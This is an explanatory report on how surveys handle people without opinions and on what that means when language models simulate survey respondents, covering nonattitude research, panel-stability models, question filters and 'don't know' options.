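# No-opinion answers when language models stand in for survey respondents

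## Why missing opinions matter when a model answers a survey

Survey researchers have long known that many people have no opinion on a question they are asked, and that most of them answer anyway if the format pushes them to. The same problem now arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and academics use the models to simulate survey respondents, and academics also put survey questions to the models to see which opinions appear in the answers. In both cases, whoever runs the survey has to decide whether the model may answer "don't know" and what to do with that answer.

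In an invented example, a polling firm wants to know whether the public would replace a flat harbour fee with a charge by weight of cargo. Of every 1,000 adults, 300 favour the change, 200 oppose it, and 500 have never thought about harbour fees and have no view. The firm asks a language model instead of the public and gets 60 percent in favour, 40 percent against, and no one without an opinion.

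How accurate the model's 60 to 40 split looks depends on which human figures the firm compares it with. It exactly matches the split among the 500 people with an opinion, 300 of whom support the change. But it is badly wrong as a description of the whole public, because only 30 percent of all adults support the change. If the firm had polled real people without offering "don't know", and the 500 without a view had picked sides at random, the result would have been about 550 to 450, and the model would look about five points off.

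The opinion-holding rate is the share of respondents who give a substantive answer when they are free not to, here 50 percent. The conditional split is how those answers divide, here 60 to 40. The model returned only the conditional split, not the opinion-holding rate.

Real surveys show the same effect. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36 percent of US adults said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Drop the unsure and rescale the rest to 100, and the figures become roughly 55, 18 and 27. Just over a third of the public has turned into a majority. (The question is partly one of fact, so many of the unsure may simply lack information. The arithmetic is the same.)

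### What an empty answer can mean

Survey data can contain several different things in place of an opinion, and one question is enough to distinguish them. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) asked what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. It offered five answers from "very positive" to "very negative", followed by "not sure".

A respondent has a nonattitude when they answer a question without having a real opinion on it. For example, someone who has never thought about AI might tick "somewhat positive" to get to the next screen. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research, Tom W. Smith (1981) lists the usual motives: people want to hide their ignorance, please the interviewer, or do what they see as their duty as respondents. He cites a Gallup poll in which 96 percent gave an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget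 was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced. Only 3 percent both knew it was in deficit and came close to the size of the deficit. This suggests that some of the opinions were nonattitudes but doesn't prove it, since a person can sincerely care about deficits without knowing this year's figure. Smith also complains that the concept has no clear boundary. It plainly covers people who have no idea what the question refers to, but it apparently also covers people who understand the question, had no prior feeling about it, and form a sincere view on the spot.

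A don't-know answer, such as ticking "not sure", is a respondent's statement that they have no opinion or no knowledge, whether the questionnaire offers that option or the person volunteers it. Someone who refuses to answer may well have a view of AI but tells the interviewer that it is private. Item nonresponse is any missing substantive answer to a single question, which includes don't-knows, refusals, and questions that web respondents leave blank.

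The middle option, "Equally positive and negative", is a substantive answer. It is the right choice for someone who has read a good deal about AI and expects its benefits and harms to cancel out. People with no view also choose it, which is one way nonattitudes get into the data.

Abstention means any output in which a model, as itself or in a role, gives no substantive answer. A model playing a retired nurse abstains if it outputs "not sure." It also abstains if it drops the role and outputs a sentence about being an AI without personal views. The second output is a model refusal, because it comes from the model's policy or training and has nothing to do with the nurse.

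Data files often merge these different kinds of missing answers. In the tables for the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) explains that "no answer" combines web respondents who skipped the question with telephone respondents who refused or said they didn't know how to answer. Don't-know answers are listed separately only where the questionnaire offered everyone "not sure". Later processing can add more blanks. An analyst who wants a two-sided result may set the middle answers to missing, and a script that cannot match a model's output to any listed option will record nothing. A blank cell may therefore mean that the respondent didn't know, didn't want to say, was hurrying or felt ambivalent, or that the output was in the wrong format. Nonattitudes mostly cause the opposite problem, where a cell contains an answer but the respondent had no real opinion, although someone who would guess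 on the telephone may just as easily skip the question on the web.

### How a model produces an answer distribution

An answer distribution is the set of shares that fall on each answer option. In a human survey it comes from counting people, while in a language model it comes from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these probabilities with the words "Can you come". A model is likely to give "home" a high probability as the next word and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home".

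A survey prompt sets out the question and the numbered options, then stops where the answer should go. If the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 2 a probability of 0.4, its answer distribution is 60 to 40. Where a company's interface does not show the probabilities, researchers have the model write out answers and count them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used both methods in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. With two open models, they read the probabilities of the option digits, which together accounted for more than 99 percent of the total probability on average. With the closed model GPT-6.1-Sol, they had to rely on one written answer per question for each simulated person.

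That 99 percent means that the models kept to the answer format. It is not evidence that the people they played would have had an opinion, because a model can assign probability to a digit for "don't know" only if the researcher includes one in the list.

The 60 to 40 split is also ambiguous. A probability of 0.6 for one described person might reflect that six in ten such people favour the harbour charge, or it might equally reflect that the model had little training data on what such people think. Neither means that the person has no view, and a researcher cannot tell from the two numbers whether that is the case.

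### Models that play the public

The first use of models is to have one model play many people, each based on a description, so that their combined answers represent public opinion. Each person the model plays is a simulated respondent, and a set of them is a silicon sample. Pew Research Center says some companies now use silicon sampling instead of interviewing people.

The term comes from Argyle and colleagues, who used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of the US electorate. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory based on up to ten of that person's answers, including race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and interest in politics. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded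 the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the candidates' names.

The reasoning behind this fits in one line:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here P(V) is the share of the public that votes a certain way, P(V | B) is the chance that a person with backstory B votes that way, and P(B) is how common that backstory is. A model's training text comes from internet users, who are a skewed sample of any country, so the model's own P(B) is wrong. Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from the election study and used GPT-3 only to estimate P(V | B). If those estimates are accurate, the resulting P(V) is too.

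GPT-3 came fairly close to the human participants on votes. Its average probability of a vote for Donald Trump in 2016 was 0.432, against 0.477 among the participants. When Argyle and colleagues turned each probability into a single vote, the simulated vote matched the real one for 85 to 89 percent of people, depending on the year.

But the simulated citizens could not abstain. For each backstory, Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of the words that referred to each major candidate, ignored every other word, and rescaled the two sums so that P(V | B) added up to 1 across the two candidates. If GPT-3 had put half its probability on "nobody" for an indifferent citizen, the result would not have shown it.

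The fit was also worst among people one would expect to have weak opinions. The simulated vote matched the real one 97 percent of the time for strong partisans in all three years, but only 53 to 62 percent of the time for pure independents, where a coin toss would match about 50 percent. Among people with no interest in politics, the match ranged from 74 to 81 percent. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents know and care least about politics and are the most conflicted about the two candidates. This is only indirect evidence about missing opinions, because a vote is an act rather than an opinion, and because an independent's backstory lacks the party label that is so useful for predicting votes. Still, the poorer fit in these groups doesn't show in an average over the whole sample.

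In a further study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a mock interview with a participant's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. The original ANES question on ideology asks people to place themselves on a scale, "or haven't you thought much about this?" The last phrase is a filter that invites people to admit they have no opinion. The version for GPT-3 listed seven positions from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative" and left out the filter. Where a participant had no answer on file, the template dropped the question, so the interview omitted the fact that this person had not thought about it. To compare like with like, Argyle and colleagues kept only the 1,782 of 4,270 cases with valid answers to everything from both the human and the model. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about people who had no answer to give.

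Forced choice, a format that leaves no way to decline or say "don't know", is still used with models several generations newer than GPT-3. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 640 simulated Koreans, usually played by GPT-6-sol, choose one of two positions on each of eight questions. The result for each question is the share that chose position A, and everyone else counts toward position B.

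### Models that answer for themselves

In the second use, researchers ask the model a question without describing a person for it to answer as. They compare its answers with those of a population, or add them up into a position on a political scale. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews both kinds of work. The sources of questions it lists include Pew's regular survey panel, cross-national surveys of values, and the political compass tests that people take online for fun. Most of the opinion-poll studies in the review found that models' answers differ from the public's, and several found that they lean left.

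Such a study measures the model's alignment, meaning how closely its answers agree with those of a population or a political position. The measured alignment can depend on how the researcher asks. Ma and colleagues cite work in which different prompts, including ones that force the model to pick an option, led to different results. They also cite evidence that the model's first-word probabilities do not always agree with the answer it goes on to write.

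An abstention therefore means something different in each use. When a model plays a retired nurse, the goal is to match how often people like her say "not sure". The model's own refusals distort that measure, so the researcher should count them separately. When the model answers for itself, a refusal may be the finding. If a model declines nine in ten political questions and picks the left-leaning option when a prompt forbids it to decline, the label "left-leaning model" doesn't describe it well without further explanation.

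### What a study has to find out

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on prominent issues, and Tom Smith puts the extreme estimate at 80 percent of people on a single question. Critics blamed poor questions for the unsteady answers Converse took as evidence. In either case, even if nearly everyone answers a survey, that does not prove nearly everyone has a view, and a model that reproduces the answers may be reproducing guesses.

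A study also has to check whether the model gives no-opinion answers where people have no opinion. The general accuracy of synthetic surveys gives little reason to assume that it does. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew study, Aaron Smith and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports that nearly all synthetic respondents give the same answer to some questions. On those questions, few respondents can answer "don't know" unless that is the answer they share.

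Ruling out abstention also affects how a simulation is scored. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) separates studies that check each simulated answer against the matching person's answer from studies that compare whole distributions, question by question. A comparison of distributions could easily include "don't know" as one more share to match, but researchers often remove it first. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) excludes "don't know" and "refused", rescales the remaining options to 100 percent, and leaves a simulation with an abstention option to future work. It does this so that the human and simulated distributions cover the same options, which is sensible, but the resulting score measures only the split among people who gave an opinion. On the harbour fee, the model's 60 to 40 split would get full marks whether 5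 percent or 95 percent of the public had no view.

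## Estimating how many people hold a real opinion

A single poll cannot show which answers are nonattitudes. In the data file, "I favour the harbour charge" looks the same whether the respondent has worked on the docks for twenty years or picked a side to please the interviewer. But people who pick a side at random will often pick the other side if asked again. Researchers therefore look for nonattitudes with a panel, a survey that asks the same people the same questions more than once. They call each round of interviews a wave.

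In panel surveys, many people usually change their answers from one interview to the next. Political scientists disagree about what these changes mean. Using much the same data, they have estimated that anywhere from a fifth of people to nearly everyone holds a real opinion.

### Converse's panel

Philip Converse based his argument on interviews that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted with a national sample of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. For the policy questions, people agreed or disagreed with statements, for instance that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical question, 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

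Smith gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between the same people's answers in different waves of the panel. This correlation is called test-retest reliability. A value of 1 means everyone keeps their position relative to everyone else, and a value of 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second. Party loyalty was far more stable in the same panel.

Converse doubted that people had changed their minds, partly because the overall shares barely moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly. Also, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted, the link should have been weaker over four years than over two.

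He proposed that some of the public have a fixed opinion and give it every time, while the rest have no opinion and answer at random. Random answers don't become more random as the years pass.

Three waves of data can test this model. Anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Those who stayed on one side are a mixture of fixed respondents and random ones who repeated their answer by chance, in proportions the model gives. On the power and housing question, the model predicted correlations of 0.00 for the changers and 0.47 for the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

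The other questions fit less well, and Converse attributed this to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds. He roughly counted the people with real opinions by leaving out those whose answers changed and those who at some point admitted to having no opinion. By this count, fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing, and there was no clear majority with a real opinion on any of the eight issues he examined.

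### Blaming the question instead

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, re-examined the same panel and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans have true attitudes. They argued that a person's answers can vary while the underlying attitude stays the same, because of a passing mood or because the options are too coarse to express the attitude. Smith accepts the distinction between attitudes and answers but warns that a researcher who assumes a stable attitude behind every answer will interpret any amount of change as variation around that attitude.

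Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, also blamed the questions, though he found Pierce and Rose's statistics idiosyncratic and called Converse's reply to them powerful. He treated each answer as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

X is the recorded answer, T is the person's true opinion, and E is error that comes from vague questions and vague response categories.

A simplified version shows how this changes the conclusion. Suppose the errors have nothing to do with the true opinions or with each other, and that they make up the same share of the variation in every wave. Then the correlation between two waves is the reliability of the question (the part of the variation that comes from T) multiplied by the stability of the true opinions. With reliability ρ and stabilities s₁₂ and s₂₃ for the two gaps, and assuming that changes in the first gap have no bearing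 on changes in the second:

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂  
r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃  
r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃  
so ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4 and both stabilities equal 1, which means the true opinions haven't moved and every changed answer is error. Yet Converse took this same pattern, a four-year correlation as strong as the two-year one, as a sign of random answering. Achen's estimates for Converse's data also indicated stable opinions, with nearly all the inconsistency coming from vague questions.

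Achen expected the data to break two of his assumptions, including the assumption that errors are independent of opinions, because a person who strongly agrees can only err towards the middle. He judged the damage slight because merging five response categories into three left the results virtually the same. A more serious limit for counting missing opinions is that he estimated reliability only from people who gave an opinion in all three waves, so the result doesn't cover those who openly said they had none.

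Converse had anticipated the objection that bad questions made answers unstable. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers on it that were nearly as stable as party loyalty, which suggested that the wording worked for people who cared about the issue. Achen, however, compared how much error the answers of different kinds of respondents contained and found only slight differences.

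### The same answers under two models

An invented example shows why the two sides could argue for so long over one panel. Suppose 70 percent of people give the same answer to a yes/no question in two waves.

Under Model A, a share f of the public has a fixed opinion and the rest flip coins. Coin flippers match their earlier answer half the time, so:

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.70, which gives f = 0.40

Under Model B, everyone has a true view and gives the wrong answer with probability e. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

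(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.70, which gives e(1 − e) = 0.15 and e = 0.184

So 60 percent of the public has no opinion under Model A, and nobody lacks one under Model B. A third wave doesn't help. The share who give the same answer all three times is:

Model A: 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55  
Model B: (1 − e)³ + e³ = 1 − 3e(1 − e) = 0.55

When a question has only two possible answers, one person's answers in three waves contain three matching pairs if they are all the same, and exactly one otherwise. If a share S of people give the same answer in all three waves, the average number of matching pairs per person is 3S + (1 − S). With 70 percent agreement between every pair of waves, that average must be 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so S is 0.55 under any model.

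With a fourth wave, the models finally part:

Model A: 0.40 + 0.60/8 = 0.475  
Model B: (1 − e)⁴ + e⁴ = 1 − 4e(1 − e) + 2[e(1 − e)]² = 0.445

| Share of respondents (percent) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two waves | 70 | 70 |
| Same answer in three waves | 55 | 55 |
| Same answer in four waves | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Three answers one way, one the other | 30 | 42 |
| Two answers each way | 22.5 | 13.5 |

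Even if the 70 percent were known exactly, a study would need about 2,200 people to stay for all four waves to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap of three percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. The difference in the bottom row of the table is easier to detect, because coin flippers often split their answers two and two, while people with a true view seldom do. By the same calculation, about 130 people would be enough.

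Both models assume that nobody truly changes their mind and that nobody remembers an earlier answer and repeats it. They also assume that errors and guesses are equally likely in either direction. If guessers lean towards "yes", they repeat themselves more often, and Model A will count some of them as having opinions. Someone who truly changes from yes to no halfway through also gives two of each answer, which makes Model A look better than it should. The order of the answers can reveal this, because under either model yes-yes-no-no should be no more common than yes-no-yes-no.

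The example also shows a weakness in Converse's test. Under Model B, a person who answered yes and then no has made exactly one error, and so has a person who answered no and then yes. The two are equally likely to have a true "yes", so a changer's second answer doesn't help predict the third. Model B therefore predicts zero correlation among the changers on a yes/no question, just as Model A does.

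### More questions, or more reasons

Four-wave panels are rare, so Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) instead averaged many questions on the same subject in *The Strength of Issues*. If a badly worded question pushes someone's answer up and another pushes it down, the two errors partly cancel in the average. The averages were much steadier than single answers, and the researchers concluded that stable opinions on broad areas of policy are widespread.

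Averaging several questions also reduces the noise from people who answer by coin flip. Take four yes/no questions like the one above and suppose that the same people have fixed answers to all four, always on the same side. The part of the variation that persists stays at 0.4, while the random part falls from 0.6 to 0.6/4 = 0.15. The correlation between waves therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.4/0.55, or 0.73, under both models. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, make the general point that averaging reduces random noise whatever its source, so a steadier average doesn't show that the questions were at fault.

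Zaller and Feldman (1987) argue in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that both sides had too simple a picture of the person answering. They cite Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people about equality. One man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people were undeserving, but "welfare cheats" made him angry. He had many opinions, and his answer depended on which ones he had in mind.

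Zaller and Feldman looked for the same thing in a telephone survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The survey asked about a guaranteed standard of living, aid to Black Americans and the level of government services. Half the respondents described what came to mind and then answered, while the other half answered and then described what had been on their minds. Those who described their thoughts first made about four substantive remarks per issue, and almost all made at least one. About 40 percent raised points on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews.

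This is good evidence against the idea that most people have no thoughts on such issues, but weaker evidence that the remarks determine the answers. Asking people to think aloud may create some of the conflict, a worry Zaller and Feldman raise about Hochschild's interviews. Zaller and Feldman also could not easily tell how much respondents cared about the points they raised, and had relatively few changed answers to explain, perhaps because their own interviews were only a month apart.

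On their account, people answer from a mix of partly conflicting considerations. Someone with three reasons for the harbour charge and one against, who answers from whichever comes to mind, will say yes 75 percent of the time. A person's probability of saying yes can therefore be anything between 0 and 1, whereas Model A allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, and Model B only 0.184 and 0.816. If each person's probability stays constant over time and any two waves agree 70 percent of the time, the share of people who give the same answer in all four waves must fall between 44.5 and 47.5 percent, however the probabilities vary across the public. Models A and B give the two ends of that range. A result of 46 percent would suggest that people differ by degrees in how firmly they lean. That would support Smith's view that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, and a researcher who wanted one number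 for "people with a real opinion" would have to choose a cutoff.

### Where the 20 to 40 percent comes from

The pattern of changes alone cannot show why answers are unstable, so Freeder and colleagues looked at who changes. If vague questions cause the instability, the answers of well-informed and poorly informed people should be about equally unstable. Earlier studies had tested this using general political knowledge and got mixed results. Freeder and colleagues instead measured whether people knew where the parties stood on the specific issue. They counted people as knowing only if they correctly placed the two parties or candidates relative to each other in both waves.

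In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, each person's answers to four economic questions were averaged. The correlation between the two waves was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who got none right. General knowledge made much less difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 across fifths of the sample ranked by knowledge. Across six panels with four economic questions each, two American and four British, the correlation averaged 0.82 for people with all four placements right and 0.34 for people with none.

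To estimate a share of the public from the correlations, they treated groups with a correlation of 0.70 or more as having moderately stable views. In the 1992–96 American panel, these were the 37 percent who placed the parties or candidates correctly on at least four of five issues. The share of Americans was roughly 25 to 50 percent, depending on the panel. They then excluded people who knew the positions but disagreed with their own party, because on most issues these people also gave unstable answers. Only 70 to 80 percent of those who knew the positions agreed with their party on a given issue, so this exclusion lowered the estimate to about 20 to 40 percent.

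The same person also gave more stable answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't. Differences in how carefully people answer surveys can't easily explain this. But the estimate of 20 to 40 percent would change with a cutoff of 0.60 or 0.80. It also comes mainly from economic questions. On issues such as abortion, even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views.

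A deeper objection is that a stable answer isn't necessarily a real opinion. Someone who repeats the party's line every time is perfectly stable, and Freeder and colleagues themselves suspect that this is common. Conversely, Agerberg and Christensen argue in *Beyond Black and White* that people who are unsure what they think will naturally waver. They let respondents express that uncertainty and interviewed them three times over a year. The unsure respondents were less stable and easier to persuade, but unlike random answers, theirs often had enough structure to predict how they would later change. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, go further and argue that the public's apparent instability is overstated.

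Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, used four waves of interviews, as the yes/no example requires. In Switzerland, 669 people answered questions on six policies against car pollution in all four waves, over nearly two years. Hill and Kriesi estimated the size of three groups: people who stay on one side, people who switch sides once and permanently, and people who waver with no pattern over time. Depending on the policy, they estimated that 37 to 58 percent stayed on one side, 39 to 58 percent wavered, and only 2 to 8 percent switched permanently.

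This resembles Converse's picture with a larger steady group, except that the waverers were not equally likely to agree and disagree. On promoting electric vehicles, they agreed about 70 percent of the time and disagreed 24 percent. They gave a "no opinion" answer only 2 to 7 percent of the time, so counting those answers would have missed nearly all the waverers. The model does not count people as steady if they cross sides even once by mistake, so if Achen is right that some answers are slips, the true steady share is higher.

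Recent work suggests that slips are common even when people do have a preference. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* finds that answers are barely more stable when respondents know their own preferences and the questions are of high quality. PPC Land reports in *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* that an average of 23.0 percent of answers changed across 53 of the study's online surveys. If that figure came from yes/no questions and everyone had a true view, about 13 percent of answers would be mistaken. A researcher who applied Model A to the same figure would conclude that 46 percent of the public had no opinion. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the 30 percent who change their answers in the example above.

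Together, these studies make it hard to believe either that 80 percent of people are guessing on a typical issue or that nearly everyone has a settled view. The 20 to 40 percent figure is best read as the share of people with stable opinions on economic policy in the United States, and it doesn't show that everyone else has nothing in mind.

### When there is only one wave

Most people who want to compare a model with a poll have a single wave of human data and no money for a second. The best substitute is a published panel that asked the same question or a similar one. If *a* is the share of people who gave the same yes/no answer twice, then 2*a* − 1 is Model A's estimate of the share with a fixed opinion. For Converse's typical question, on which 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side, the estimate is 30 percent. This is best reported as the low end of a range whose high end, under Model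 B, is 100 percent.

When borrowing such a figure, both the time between interviews and the mix of respondents matter. In a panel that Freeder and colleagues ran with less than four months between interviews, answers were much steadier than in most of the others. In Alwin and Krosnick's *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991), older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers.

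If the questionnaire can still be changed, one or two knowledge questions are worth adding, ideally on where the parties stand on the issue. Factual questions are useful too, but they don't cleanly separate people who hold a real opinion from those who don't. Smith describes a survey in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which 14 to 47 percent of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Among people who missed a basic fact about the issue, 62 to 83 percent gave one. As with the budget deficit, some of them may still have had a sincere view.

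Survey data often already include the strength of each answer. In the Swiss panel, steady respondents who took a side chose "strongly" 57 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 27 percent for waverers. These rates imply that, on speed limits, about three in four people who answered "strongly" held a steady opinion, compared with about one in three who answered "mildly". This somewhat overstates how well strength identifies steady opinions, because the model also used strength to sort people into the groups. Asking people how certain they are may also help, although Luttrell, Petty and Briñol describe mixed earlier results for certainty alone in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*. Ratings of importance can mislead. In the Gallup poll on the balanced budget, 65 percent of those who called the issue very important knew that the budget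 was in deficit, compared with 85 percent of those who called it unimportant.

Web surveys usually record response times at no extra cost, but response times are the hardest of these signs to interpret. A fast answer may come from someone with a firm opinion or someone clicking through to the end, and a slow one from someone inventing a view or weighing one they have held for years. Response times are more useful for dropping answers given too quickly for anyone to have read the question than for estimating how many people had an opinion.

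## Choosing between filters, "don't know" options and forced answers

Response times and ratings of opinion strength can only be used on people who have answered. A survey can also let people without an opinion decline to answer, and question formats differ in how easy they make this.

In a web survey, a forced-choice question keeps the page from advancing until the respondent picks an answer. If an interviewer accepts "don't know" but never mentions it, respondents have to volunteer it. Other surveys include "don't know" in the list of answers. A quasi-filter puts the invitation to say "don't know" in the question itself, usually as a closing phrase. A full filter is a separate question asked first, and only people who say they have an opinion are then asked about the issue. Usage varies, and Olson, Watanabe and Smyth (2018) also use "quasi-filter" for a question with an added "don't know"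 option, so checking what respondents saw or heard helps.

### What the formats do to the don't-know rate

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the effect of these formats with split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of the same question to randomly chosen parts of a sample. Their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes one from the 1974 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares it with a repeat from 1982.

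Interviewers asked whether local courts dealt "too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". For half the sample, they added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" This phrase raised don't-know answers from 6.8 to 29.0 percent in 1974 and from 3.8 to 14.4 percent in 1982.

Smith gives 20 to 25 percentage points as the typical rise in "don't know" answers in Schuman and Presser's experiments. He also reports a 1978 experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said "don't know" rose from 4.7 percent when that answer wasn't mentioned to 22.4 percent when it was an explicit option. So the effect isn't limited to distant subjects on which people lack facts.

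A question format that should make it easier to decline to answer doesn't always lead more people to decline. Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions*, randomly assigned members of a Dutch web panel to seven versions of a questionnaire, which 29,333 people completed. Some versions began with a weak filter, "Do you have an opinion on this or not?", and others with a stronger one, "Have you already heard or read enough about it to have an opinion?" The remaining versions had no filter.

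| Format | How a respondent declines | US courts question, 1974 and 1982 (percent) | Dutch panel, average over 17 questions, 2011 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Cannot decline | not tested | 0 |
| Volunteered don't know | Says so unprompted, or skips the question on the web | 6.8 and 3.8 | 1 |
| Offered don't know | Picks it from the list | not tested | 8 |
| Quasi-filter | Accepts the closing phrase of the question | 29.0 and 14.4 | not tested |
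| Full filter, no listed don't know | Says "no" to a separate question first, or skips the main question | not tested | 6 (weak) and 7 (strong) |

The two columns come from very different groups, so only figures within the same column can be reliably compared. Members of the Dutch panel, which belonged to a television news programme, had signed up to answer questions about current affairs. Almost half had a higher-education degree, compared with about a third of the population. They probably have opinions on more issues than most people do.

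In the Dutch panel, slightly fewer people gave no opinion with the full filter than with a plain "don't know" option, and on some questions far fewer did. Asked whether Libya would in time become a normal democratic country, 23 percent chose "don't know" when it was listed, but only 8 percent declined to answer with the weak filter and no such option. On how to solve the pension funds' deficits, the figures were 30 and 13 percent. A likely reason is that a filter is about the subject, while the main question is about something more specific. Someone may have opinions about Libya and still be unable to predict its future.

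The opposite happened on the opening question, which asked people to place themselves on a scale about income differences. In the version with the strong filter and a "don't know" option, 19 percent answered "no" to the filter, while only 1 percent chose "don't know" in the version without a filter. The rate of "no" answers dropped after the first two questions. Van de Maat suggests that people were still learning how the format worked.

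### Opinion floating

Many people give an opinion when a question doesn't offer "don't know" but choose "don't know" when it does. Schuman and Presser called them floaters. Each person in a split-ballot experiment sees only one version of the question, so researchers can't identify individual floaters. But because the versions are assigned at random, researchers can subtract one group's results from the other's to find how many floaters there are and what opinions they give when "don't know" isn't offered.

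For the courts question in 1974, the subtraction goes as follows, in percent of the whole sample:

Not harshly enough: 77.9 − 60.3 = 17.6  
Too harshly or about right: 15.3 − 10.7 = 4.6  
All floaters: 17.6 + 4.6 = 22.2

If the extra phrase persuades some people (the floaters) to decline but doesn't change anyone else's answer, then 79 percent of the floaters thought the courts were not harsh enough, close to the 85 percent among people who gave an opinion despite the filter.

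If the floaters had answered at random, as Converse's model of nonattitudes requires, 11.1 percent of the sample would have gone to each side. Instead, the two sides were 13 points apart, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so most of these floaters were probably not answering at random. They may have had a weak opinion about the courts, or they may have had none and answered from a general feeling about crime.

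Because the floaters resembled everyone else, the split among respondents who gave an opinion is nearly the same in both versions. In 1974, 84 percent of them said "not harshly enough" in the plain version and 85 percent in the filtered one. In 1982, the figures were 90 and 89 percent.

As a share of the whole sample, however, "not harshly enough" answers rose by 8 points between 1974 and 1982 in the plain version and by 16 points in the filtered version. Much of the 16-point rise came from the fall in don't-know answers. Comparing a plain poll from one year with a filtered poll from the other would give a badly wrong picture of the trend.

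### Opinions on laws nobody has heard of

Researchers have also asked about laws on which almost nobody could have an opinion, and Smith reviews several of these studies. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two extremely obscure bills, 26 to 31 percent gave an opinion. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented, should be repealed, a third took a side.

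These figures show that a substantial minority of people will answer a question about almost anything, and that about two-thirds will admit to having no opinion even when the question doesn't invite them to. On real issues, the share who answer without having an opinion could be higher or lower, because people recognise the words but may not have thought about the policy.

Smith distinguishes three ways people can form an opinion on a law they don't know. They may confuse it with a real law, which seems to be rare. They may hide their ignorance by picking a side blindly. Or they may guess the meaning from the name and answer the question they think it asks. The Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure bills, dealt with bank regulation, but many people apparently took it for a measure against inflation and supported it because they wanted lower inflation.

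Such an answer follows from a real attitude towards something other than the act in question, so it isn't random. If the respondent makes the same guess next year, they will give the same answer, and a panel study could count them as having a stable opinion on a law they have never heard of.

Smith reports in *Educated Don't Knows* that, on ordinary questions, people without a high-school education fail to give an opinion two to three times as often as people with a college education. But on the questions about obscure and invented laws, the less educated were more likely to give an opinion. Smith suggests that they were more confused about the issues, more willing to guess at a meaning, or under more pressure to hide what they took for ignorance.

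The reversal disappeared when the question ended with a phrase such as "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" People at different levels of education then declined to give an opinion at rates within two points of each other for all three laws. This supports the idea that the plain version pressures people to answer and that a filter relieves that pressure.

But a question about an invented law can show only the benefit of a filter. Nobody has a real opinion on such a law, so everyone who declines to answer is right to do so, even those who just want to get to the next question. On a real issue, people who decline for that reason may have opinions that the survey loses.

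### Do filters remove noise or opinions?

Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and colleagues made this objection in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). Answering a question properly takes work, because respondents have to understand it, recall what they know and believe, and combine this into a judgement. Some people settle for an answer that will do, which survey researchers call satisficing. When "don't know" is offered, choosing it takes very little effort.

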